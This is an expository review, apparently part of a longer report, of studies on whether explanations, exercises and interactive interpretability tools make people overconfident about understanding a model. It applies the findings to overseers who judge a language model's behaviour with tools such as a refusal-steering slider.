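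The visitors never tried to juggle, so failure cannot explain why holding the pins lowered their ratings. For the same reason, the experiment does not show that the lower ratings were more accurate. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that watchers learn what the steps look like but overlook how they feel, and that holding a 1.6-kilogram pin gives them some sense of this. The visitors were not very confident to begin with, and those who held the pins had rated their juggling ability at only 1.85 out of 7.

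An overseer who has only watched a colleague steer a model is in a similar position to the visitors before they touched the pins. Using the tool herself might make her less sure that she can steer a model well. But her job is to judge what the model will do, and using the tool could still make her more confident in those judgments.

### Exercises after a video

Exercises are another way to get viewers to use what they watch. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with German students training to teach in primary schools. All watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. In the first experiment, 88 students then had 30 minutes to apply its main ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill and a wind turbine powering a lamp, while another 96 did no exercise.

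Students who did the exercise lowered their average rating of their understanding from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, while the other group averaged 3.59. Both groups then answered about half the questions on a knowledge test correctly, so the exercise made students less sure of their understanding without changing how well they did on the test.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer consider the lower ratings more realistic, given the poor test scores. But a rating of 3.3 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular score, so it is hard to say which group was better calibrated. They also found that ratings followed test scores more closely after the exercise, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.21 in the other group. This would suggest better self-knowledge, but a difference that small could easily be chance in groups of this size.

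The questions also changed between the two ratings. For example, some questions about whether the video was easy to understand became questions about whether the task was. A student who found the wind turbine difficult could have given a lower rating without changing her mind about how well she understood energy.

The second experiment compared applying the ideas with retelling the video, in groups of 30 and 36 students. Ratings fell from 3.57 to 3.21 among students who applied the ideas and from 3.70 to 3.53 among those who retold the video. Ratings and test scores straight after the exercise were not significantly correlated in either group.

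About a month later, that correlation was 0.50 among students who had done either exercise and 0.03 among those who had only watched. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as evidence of a lasting benefit. However, fewer than 50 students were left in these groups, and those who had only watched knew less about energy from the start. Their confidence had also fallen a long way without any exercise, to an average rating of 2.49, compared with 3.10 and 2.92 in the two exercise groups.

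Together, the two experiments give fairly good evidence that applying an idea to new cases makes people less confident that they understand it, but much weaker evidence that doing so helps them tell what they know from what they don't.

### An interactive lesson on an algorithm

Of these studies, *Mind the Gap* (Bao and Hosseini, 2023) comes closest to testing what happens when a person uses an interpretability tool. In an online experiment, 150 people learned an algorithm for matching the members of two groups, such as doctors and hospitals. About a third read a text, a third watched a video and a third used an interactive module, where they could enter their own data or generate it at random, then step forwards and backwards through an animation of the algorithm.

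People who used the interactive module rated their own comprehension significantly higher than people in the video or text group did. On a five-question test, however, they averaged 2.13, compared with 2.61 for the video and 2.32 for the text. These score differences were not statistically significant, so the module may not have been worse than the video, but in this experiment it seems to have made people feel they understood more without improving their understanding.

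Bao and Hosseini interpret their results more favourably. They suggest that videos create false confidence, because the video group rated its comprehension lower than the interactive group did, yet was about as confident of running the algorithm correctly. But the video group also had the highest average score, so its confidence was no less justified than the interactive group's.

The experiment has other weaknesses. People spent an average of less than six minutes on the lesson, and Bao and Hosseini acknowledge that scores may have been too low to reveal differences between the groups. They also found that people wanted more edge cases than random data and their own examples provided. An overseer who writes all her own prompts may miss edge cases too.

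### What a steering slider resembles

Hands-on practice can correct an illusion of learning or strengthen it, depending on what happens when the person is wrong. Bjork distinguishes performance, how well someone does during training, from learning, a lasting change that also helps in new situations. Some conditions improve performance but do little for learning, and people who practise under them tend to overestimate their competence. His examples include keeping the task the same and giving feedback after every attempt.

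Bjork describes an experiment in which people learned a movement similar to a tennis backhand. Those who got feedback after every attempt did better during training than those who got a summary after every 15 attempts, but worse on a test two days later. He also reports that varying the task slows progress in training but can help people use a skill in new settings.

A steering slider has both of the features Bjork warns about, because the task stays the same and the overseer sees the result every time. She keeps one fraud request on the screen, and the model refuses it when she turns up the refusal direction and complies when she turns it down. Nobody in Bjork's studies steered a language model, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that an hour of this could leave her more confident than her knowledge justifies.

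Throwing a dart is different because it directly tests the thrower's belief that she can hit the bull's-eye. The overseer's belief is about requests she hasn't tried, so moving the slider again on the same request does not test it. Steered text does get worse when the strength is too high, but this teaches her only about the strength.

She can make the slider more like the dart by changing the request instead of the strength, and by writing down what she expects before she looks. Even then, surprises may be rare. In the image study by Suresh and colleagues, steering towards refusal occasionally produced an answer instead. An overseer trying questions at random would need about 14 to 35 of them for a 50% chance of seeing this once.

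## Loan predictions with feature attributions

Many AI systems come with explanations of single decisions, leaving users to work out how the system behaves in general. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used the re-rating method from the device experiments to test whether such explanations make people overrate their understanding of a model.

The study's model predicted the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. This one had 100, too many for a person to follow. The explanations related the model's inputs to its output without showing its internals, so the study concerns a simpler kind of tool than one for patching or steering.

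### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

The model used seven facts about each applicant, such as credit history and number of dependents. Researchers call these facts features, a word they also use for something unrelated, the labelled directions in a language model's activations. An attribution method works out how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

Chromik and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In the loan data, 32 per cent of borrowers had defaulted, so every prediction starts at 32 per cent and each feature moves it up or down. One applicant had three or more dependents, which lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The contributions always add up to the prediction:

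predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the features' contributions

Dividing a prediction among features is harder when they interact. In a made-up model with two features, the prediction starts at 32 per cent. It rises to 36 per cent given only that the applicant is self-employed, to 40 given only that she lives in a rural area, and to 60 given both. If self-employment comes first, it adds 4 points and the rural address then adds 24. In the other order, the address adds 8 and self-employment adds 20. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 12 points for self-employment and 16 for the address.

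Those 28 points correctly account for the rise from 32 to 60, but they don't show that the two features matter mostly in combination. Someone who sees "+12" next to "self-employed" might expect self-employment to add 12 points to anyone's risk, when on its own it adds 4.

### Sixteen loans, two controls and five ratings

The interface, SHAPTable, looked like a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests, one per row, and the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Hovering over a cell showed the size of its effect in points. Users could sort the rows, draw a new set of 16 requests, or make up an applicant and see the model's prediction.

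The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and over video calls, with a moderator present, with another 40. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI. They went through up to five stages:

1. Study 16 requests and their predictions for five minutes, without explanations (online group only).
2. Explore SHAPTable for up to ten minutes.
3. Write 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
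4. Answer eight questions about what the model would predict for given applicants.
5. See how many answers matched the model's, along with the attributions for each applicant.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant being able to name the features and say what the model predicts, a 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much each value matters and how features interact. Participants learned these definitions at the start, so they had less room to change what they meant by "understand" than people who rated their understanding of zippers and air pumps.

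| Average rating | Online | Moderated |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring SHAPTable | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got an average of 2.66 questions right and the moderated group 2.85. Guessing would have given 1.86, since six questions had five possible answers and two had three.

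### A bad mark or an illusion?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate what they learn from such explanations because of the illusion of explanatory depth. The online results only partly support this. Ratings fell by 1.11 points after their peak, and 0.99 of that came after people saw their results. Writing an explanation, which exposes the illusion in the device experiments, lowered ratings by only 0.14 points, a statistically insignificant drop.

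People who get a bad mark have good reason to think less of their knowledge, whatever they were studying. The fall suggests that they had expected to do better and were probably overconfident, but this may be ordinary overconfidence rather than something specific to explanations. The online group was also more confident in its individual predictions than the moderated group, although it did slightly worse.

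The moderated group's results are closer to those of the people who explained zippers. Its ratings fell by 0.65 after writing, with 48 per cent of participants lowering theirs. These participants spent almost 11 minutes writing, compared with less than 7 online, and Chromik and colleagues think the moderator's presence made them reason more carefully. It could also have made them more modest. The study had no control group that gave a second rating without writing an explanation, and Meyers and colleagues found that ratings can drop a little even then. The drop here was several times larger than in Meyers and colleagues' control groups, so repetition is unlikely to explain all of it.

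It is also unclear how much the attributions contributed. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing only a table of predictions. If the final rating of 3.64 was more accurate, people were already overrating themselves before they saw any explanation, and their ratings rose another 0.42 with SHAPTable. Some of that increase could come from spending longer on the task, since no comparison group spent the same extra time without attributions.

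The content of the attributions may not have mattered much. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they believe they can look up an explanation of it, even if they never read one.

Everyone who saw the attributions could also draw new loans and make up applicants, so the study cannot show whether these controls made people more confident than a printed table would have. Most of the test questions required people to choose the right 20-point band, such as 41 to 60 per cent. Someone who knew which features mattered most, and so deserved a 4, could still have missed most of the bands. So the low scores show that people predicted the model poorly, but not exactly how far their ratings were off.

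Most participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding (85 per cent in the moderated group and 69 per cent online). Chromik and colleagues suggest building a similar procedure into explanation tools, so that users have to make predictions and see their mistakes before they rely on the system.

### From a few loans to the whole model

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they explored, and their comments give some idea of where their beliefs came from. One looked for rules "that always apply". Another sorted the table, drew several new samples and decided that credit history tracked the prediction regardless of the other features, but a few samples later he found a loan that broke this rule. A third noticed one unusually strong effect, realised that features must interact, and investigated further.

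Other participants remembered only parts of what they had seen. For example, they recalled that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that another feature, such as gender, had also affected those predictions. Some assumed that if having two dependents had a certain effect, having fewer would have a smaller effect in the same direction, and they called the model illogical when this turned out to be wrong. Participants generally understood why the model had made a particular prediction but could not tell how typical that case was.

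Researchers call an explanation of one prediction local and an account of the whole model global. *ExSum* (2022) describes how easily people draw global conclusions from local explanations. For example, they see that some strongly emotional words have a large effect on a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and conclude that all such words do. The overseer who tried ten fraud requests made the same mistake.

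Reading the attributions more carefully may not help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods that are complete and linear can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves, such as how its output responds to small changes in an input. This holds for a broad class of models that includes neural networks. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs. Shapley-based methods have both properties.

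The theorem shows only what can happen, and people who used SHAPTable did beat chance. But Bilodeau and colleagues also point to a simpler method that can work better, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. SHAPTable users could do this by making up applicants, but only one at a time. One participant asked for several rows so he could compare combinations. Likewise, an overseer who wants to know where a model stops refusing would do better to try many new requests than to study more explanations of the old ones.

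### What an explanation leaves unspecified

People can also read too much into an explanation of a single case, or mistake an overview of the model for an explanation of a single case. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They distinguished what an explanation shows from related information that it leaves unspecified but that a reader might wrongly think it contains.

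The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could check that every explanation was accurate, so any false conclusions participants drew did not come from errors in the explanations.

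Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model's full structure, as a tree or an equation

For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They could judge one statement from the explanation but not the other. The bar chart, for example, shows that the model relies heavily on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that a higher BMI raises the risk was therefore "cannot infer".

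When the explanation was enough to answer the question, 85 per cent of answers were right for the map, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the full structure. People did much worse at recognising what the explanations left out, and the best result was 39 per cent, with the counterfactual. Those who were good at reading what an explanation showed were not significantly better at recognising its limits.

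Average confidence was 72.4 for statements the explanation settled and 66.7 for those it did not, so people had some sense that the unsettled ones were harder. But their confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. On settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who did not, for all four kinds of explanation. On unsettled statements, with the bar chart and the full structure, people who wrongly inferred an answer were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't infer one. The differences on these statements were not significant for the map and the counterfactual.

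This looks like a failure of resolution, but a less worrying possible explanation is that people chose "cannot infer" simply because they felt unsure, which would make correct answers go with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues checked this and found that the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times out of eight, compared with 1.88).

That average is low, because "cannot infer" was the right answer four times out of eight. People used to quizzes may expect every question to have a definite answer, and might be more careful when a real decision depends on it. An overseer's situation is also different, because nobody gives her a list of statements with "cannot infer" as an option.

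Xuan and colleagues also argue that explanations people find easier are more misleading, but the evidence for a general link is weak. People rated the map and the bar chart easiest, and often overlooked their limits. But they rated the full structure least easy, and did not recognise its limits significantly more often than the bar chart's.

### Pairing one explanation with another

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation, chosen to correct the mistake that the first is likely to cause. They doubt that telling people what an explanation leaves out is enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list. They also doubt that letting people explore freely is enough, since users may never come across the information that would correct them.

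Their example is a model that predicts heart attack risk. Attributions show that cholesterol contributed most to one person's result, and he concludes that he only needs to lower his cholesterol. A counterfactual then shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. If he had seen only the counterfactual, he might have thought that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attributions show that cholesterol contributed more.

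On this account, a good second explanation adds something new, gives a broader or more detailed view, and repeats little, but has enough in common with the first for people to connect the two. The proposal defines the gain from a second explanation as the amount of understandable information in it minus the amount it shares with the first. But it offers only rough proxies for these amounts, such as an explanation's length or number of features, so designers still have to use their judgement.

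The proposal did not include a user study, but an earlier experiment gives it some support. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), machine learning researchers and practitioners worked with an image model. Their accuracy was 0.69 without explanations, 0.65 with global explanations and 0.82 with both global and local ones. No group had only local explanations, so those may have produced the improvement without the global ones.

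### Relying on advice and predicting a chatbot

Later experiments focused more on how people use explanations. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used the same public loan data with 306 people. Participants judged ten applicants, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their judgments. One group saw no explanations, while the others could explore them through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot based on a large language model.

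People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often, in 85 to 89 per cent of cases compared with 74 per cent for the group without, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. When people had been right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice, those without explanations kept their answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent for those with the dashboard and 11 per cent for those with the language model.

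He and colleagues suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth is the cause, but they did not have people explain the model and re-rate their understanding. Participants may instead have found the explanations persuasive. All the explanations were interactive, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of exploring an explanation from the effect of having one.

Explanations can make people both less and more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues report an experiment in which 200 people estimated prices. Finding the AI more transparent was directly associated with following wrong advice less. But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with following wrong advice more. *Perceived System Predictability*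 (2026) mentions an earlier study of stock price predictions in which explanations helped people judge whether the AI was right.

Some recent research still relies on what people say about their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people feel they better understood charts of an AI's decisions, and made them trust the AI more. Given the loan experiments, these results could reflect better understanding or just more confidence.

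*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well people could predict a model's answers, a task close to an overseer's. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, whether or not they agreed with that answer. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second was whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, participants also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

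Hong and Roth report that the explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for two language models given a similar task. The size of the improvement depended strongly on how the second question had been altered, and also on who was predicting. The weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger one already predicted fairly well without explanations. People always predicted without explanations first, so familiarity with the task may account for some of their improvement. The explanations were also the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached the answer, so the result does not directly apply to tools that read activations.

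## Interactive against static explanations

In the loan studies, everyone who saw explanations could also explore them, so those studies can't show how much the exploring mattered. Testing this requires giving one group a fixed explanation and another group the same explanation with interactive controls. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) did this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 3,888 people across three prediction tasks.

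### Sliders for a defendant's age

Two of the tasks used records of criminal defendants in the United States. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release by missing a court date or getting arrested again. In the other, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, they read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

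The AI for each task was a linear model, which gives every feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. The static version showed the AI's prediction and used colours to mark the features that pushed it one way or the other. The interactive version also let people edit the input and see how the prediction changed. They could make a defendant younger, change his race or add prior arrests, and they could delete words from a biography. It also listed the weight of each feature, which the static version did not, so the two differed in content as well as interactivity.

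Participants first worked through a few training examples and then judged 20 new cases. Each task had six groups of 216 people:

| Help with the training examples | Help with the 20 new cases |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

The researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 in the reoffending task) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Half of the new cases fell within these limits. The other half were younger defendants or shorter biographies, and the AI did worse on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the AI and from people who had no help.

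| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

### More useful but no more accurate

The controls did not make people significantly more accurate in any of the tasks. In the profession task, people did better when they could see the AI's advice, but whether that advice was static or interactive made no significant difference. The study was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between groups, so a large benefit is unlikely.

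People with controls were also no better at rejecting wrong advice. In the pretrial task, those who had controls throughout agreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often than any other group, though not significantly more than people who had static explanations throughout.

An overseer most needs to notice that a model has stopped working when cases are unfamiliar. In the pretrial task, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was younger than anyone in the training data. This probably has more to do with the cases than with any insight into the AI, because the same was true of people who never saw the AI's predictions and "agreed" only in that they happened to give the same answer.

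The controls did change how useful people found the AI's help. In both tasks about defendants, more people called the help useful when they had controls than when they had static explanations. In the reoffending task, some people trained with the controls and then judged the new cases with only the static display. They were more likely to find that display useful than people who had used it from the start.

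People can find a tool useful without being confident about a model boundary. For example, a slider can help someone decide about a defendant even if she has no view on where the AI goes wrong. The exit survey came closer to measuring confidence by asking people how many of the 20 cases they thought they and the AI had got right, but Liu and colleagues do not report the answers.

In a pilot study with 15 students, one student used the controls only on the first few examples and then no longer felt a need for them. The student said, "I just use them to see the AI's decision boundaries." Stopping may have been justified, since a linear model is simple, but nobody tested whether the student could say where the boundaries were.

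The accuracy results have a similar limitation, because participants had to predict what a defendant would do rather than what the AI would do, which is an overseer's task. The AI was right about familiar defendants only about two-thirds of the time, so someone who had learned to predict its every answer could still have misjudged many defendants. The controls may have taught people something about the AI that this test could not detect.

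### Which features people named

In the exit survey for the two tasks about defendants, people also reported which three features had most influenced their own decisions. Liu and colleagues compared these answers with the three features that correlated most strongly with what the defendants later did.

In the pretrial task, these were previous failures to appear in court, prior arrests and prior convictions. People who had used the controls named all three less often than people who had seen only static explanations, although the difference was clear only for prior convictions. They named age and type of offence more often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often.

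Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases, but they call this finding preliminary. In the reoffending data, race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with the outcome, so naming it was not simply a mistake. People with the interactive version had also seen the list of weights, and some may have named age because the list showed that the AI relied on it. They would have been right about the AI, even if age predicted reoffending poorly.

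### Testing a hunch

Another possible reason is that people with controls choose their own tests. The psychologist Peter Wason used a puzzle called the 2-4-6 task to study how people choose tests. The experimenter has in mind a rule for sequences of three numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants propose other sequences, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel sure of it.

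The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but many people guess that the numbers must go up by two. They try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" each time, and confidently announce their rule. These tests could not expose the mistake, because every sequence that goes up by two is also in increasing order. Trying 1-2-3, which they would have expected to fail, would have exposed it. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that in such studies most people try to confirm a favourite hypothesis and do not consider alternatives.

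Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, use "positive testing" to mean trying cases that one expects to have the property in question. They argue that it explains much of what psychologists call confirmation bias. People who test this way need not be trying to protect their beliefs, and the method often works, depending on how the hunch differs from the truth.

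Suppose the overseer believes her steered model refuses fraud requests and nothing else. If it actually refuses only those that mention a bank, she will discover her mistake by trying enough different fraud requests. But if it also refuses harmless questions about money, every further fraud request will seem to confirm her belief, as her first ten did.

The sliders have a similar weakness. A person who suspects that young defendants are a higher risk lowers the age and sees the prediction move. In a linear model, changing any feature with a nonzero weight changes the prediction, so almost any hunch that a feature matters will appear correct. To learn whether age matters more than missed court dates, she would have to change both and compare. If she starts with the features she already has opinions about, such as age and race, she may gather plenty of evidence about those and little about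 the rest. This explanation would fit the survey answers, but it is an inference, because the answers don't show which sliders people moved.

People may keep a hunch even after seeing a result that contradicts it. In the pilot study, the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, but one student thought it should suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues found that students tended to reject the AI's predictions when the explanations contradicted their intuitions.

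### Evidence that interactivity helps

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and listed interactivity among the things that help users. They also reported that explanations in general made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well people did when tested.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, had 199 people use different interfaces to understand an algorithm for university admissions. The interfaces were either interactive or static, and either showed the algorithm's inner workings or hid them. People understood the algorithm better with the interactive interfaces, but took longer. This study is more relevant to overseers than the defendant tasks are, because people had to understand the algorithm itself. The extra time makes the benefit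 harder to attribute to interactivity, since people who spend longer on a static explanation might also learn more from it. But more time doesn't always help, since people in the interactive groups in Liu and colleagues' experiment took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, and were no more accurate.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for hands-on learning about language models. Its tool, which Lincroft and colleagues later compared with PatchLens, runs GPT-2, a small language model, in a web browser. Users can type their own text, follow it through the model's layers, and adjust settings that control how the model picks the next word. In the evaluation, 90 people who knew little about generative AI spent up to 45 minutes with the tool, a blog post or a series of videos. They then answered seven multiple-choice questions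 without looking back at the material.

People who used the tool got 73.3 per cent of the questions right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). They rated their own understanding higher than the blog readers did and about as high as the video viewers. So the video viewers felt they understood as much as the tool's users but knew less, much like the people who watched a moonwalk 20 times. Cho and colleagues suggest that trying things out and seeing what happened helped the tool's users judge their own understanding more accurately. The results are consistent with this, but nobody asked participants how sure they were of each answer.

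The statistical tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Doubling the p-values for the quiz gives about 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tool's users were also more confident than the video viewers that they could explain the basics of a transformer, the type of model GPT-2 is, but doubling that p-value (0.047) puts it above the threshold. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not engaging with the material, so the results come from fairly motivated learners.

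The evidence that interactivity caused the improvement is weaker. The blog post and videos were existing material by other people, so their wording and pictures also differed from the tool's. The tool also had a guided tour, which users rated as its most helpful feature. Users did comparatively badly on the one topic that had no interactive elements of its own, which is some evidence that interactivity helped, but that topic may be harder.

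### Four topics and a drop in scores

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by converting interactive articles into PDFs with the same explanations but no interactive controls. They randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive article, a PDF or no tutorial, on one of four topics: fairness, diversity, how datasets represent the world, and language models. Each of the 12 groups had about 50 people. Before and after, participants answered questions about realistic cases, such as a company using AI to screen job applications.

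Scores rose significantly on the first three topics among people who used the interactive articles. Their average rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1 on datasets, for example, and from 0.69 to 0.81 on diversity. But people who had no tutorial also improved on datasets, from 0.46 to 0.58. After accounting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found that, across all topics, people with interactive articles did not do significantly better than people with PDFs (p = 0.642) or no tutorial (p = 0.127).

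Scores on questions about language models fell in all three groups. The interactive article let people hide a word in a sentence, see what a model would put there, and change the surrounding words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive. But scores fell even among people who saw no tutorial, so the second set of questions may just have been harder.

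Yet people who used the interactive article on language models rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards, at 3.77 on a five-point scale, up from 3.56. PDF readers' ratings also rose, by 0.15, while the 0.08 rise among people with no tutorial was not significant. So people felt they understood more, while test scores fell. This may not be unwarranted confidence, because the ratings covered AI in general, including whether people could use it in everyday life, and the test covered only a few specific cases. Interactivity also doesn't explain the higher ratings, since across all topics the interactive articles and the PDFs had almost the same effect on them.

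### When trying things out can correct a mistake

A model's complexity affects how much a person can learn from one test. In the linear models that Liu and colleagues used, adding a prior arrest always shifts the underlying score by the same amount, so one test shows the effect for every defendant. In a language model, the effect of changing a word depends on the rest of the text, so the same amount of tinkering reveals much less about what will happen next time. Yet even with the simple linear models, the interactive controls did not improve people's decisions about defendants.

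It also matters whether a test can prove the user wrong. A person who uses a slider to make a defendant five years younger learns what the AI would predict, but not whether the prediction is right, because the younger defendant does not exist. The slider can therefore correct her beliefs about the AI but not her beliefs about defendants, which the experiment tested. Someone who misunderstands a setting in Transformer Explainer can change it and see what the model does. An overseer's beliefs are also about the model, so running it on a new request can prove her wrong.

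That only helps if she chooses requests that might do so, and people may not choose them without guidance. The guided tour in Transformer Explainer told users what to change and where to look. Liu and colleagues propose that tools suggest changes to try, because people find it hard to think of informative ones. They also propose that tools warn users when a case is unlike the training data. After the overseer's tenth fraud request, such a tool might suggest an ordinary question about opening a bank account.

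## Practitioners using interpretability tools at work

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. People who build models for a living know more about how models go wrong, so they might learn more from the same tools and be harder to mislead. Researchers have studied this mainly with data scientists and machine learning engineers. Like an overseer, they often have to decide whether a model is ready to use.

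### A spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they commonly run into. The researchers then built these problems into a task for 11 machine learning practitioners. The task used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

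Six of the 11 practitioners used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a user can view each contribution as a curve. The other five used a more complex model with SHAP, a software package that calculates Shapley values. Neither tool showed the activations of a neural network.

Four of the six problems were faults in the data. For example, the researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data, because people often fill in missing values with the average. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. The other two problems were whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and whether 20 wrong predictions were enough to show how to improve the model.

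| Problem | Practitioners who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few errors to learn from | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but participants still noticed the four data faults only 11 times out of 44. They did much better on the last two problems, which depend more on general experience than on reading a plot.

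Participants were still confident that they understood the plots, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data, so the agreement didn't show that the data were sound.

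The ratings and the missed faults measure different things, so together they don't clearly show overconfidence. A person can be rightly confident that a curve peaks at 38 without asking why it does. Nobody asked participants how sure they were that the data had no faults. Their average trust in the tools also rose only from 3.70 to 3.90 with use, although 11 people are too few to rule out an effect.

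### Plots with the wrong names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. These participants saw the same kinds of plots but could not explore the data or the model themselves. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

Every plot had an axis showing a score, such as a Shapley value. Only 5.6 per cent of participants accurately described this score for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand it at all, often mistaking it for the model's prediction. Many others repeated the axis title, perhaps because they did not want to write more in a survey that took about 44 minutes.

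About two-thirds still rated the model highly for readiness to deploy. Some relied on its performance figures and their own past experience. Others trusted it because of the charts themselves, or made up a story to fit them. One participant who saw rearranged names wrote that education, full-time work, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". In the earlier task, the tools' popularity had also been a reason to trust them. One person said that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right".

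Rearranging the names did not significantly change how reasonable participants found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was. It did make them less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the plots had some influence, but few participants mentioned any suspicion.

Experience seemed to help. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though there were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in plots with the wrong names. People who felt they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

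### Better answers without the tools

The 2020 study had no group without tools, so it could not show whether the tools made people's judgements better or worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups, which all worked with the census data and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two groups had static plots, two had interactive dashboards, and the group without tools had to write or find code for any explanations it wanted.

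| Group | Correct answers (per cent) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59 | 19.7 |
| Static plots, GAM | 44 | 3.9 |
| Static plots, SHAP | 42 | 4.6 |
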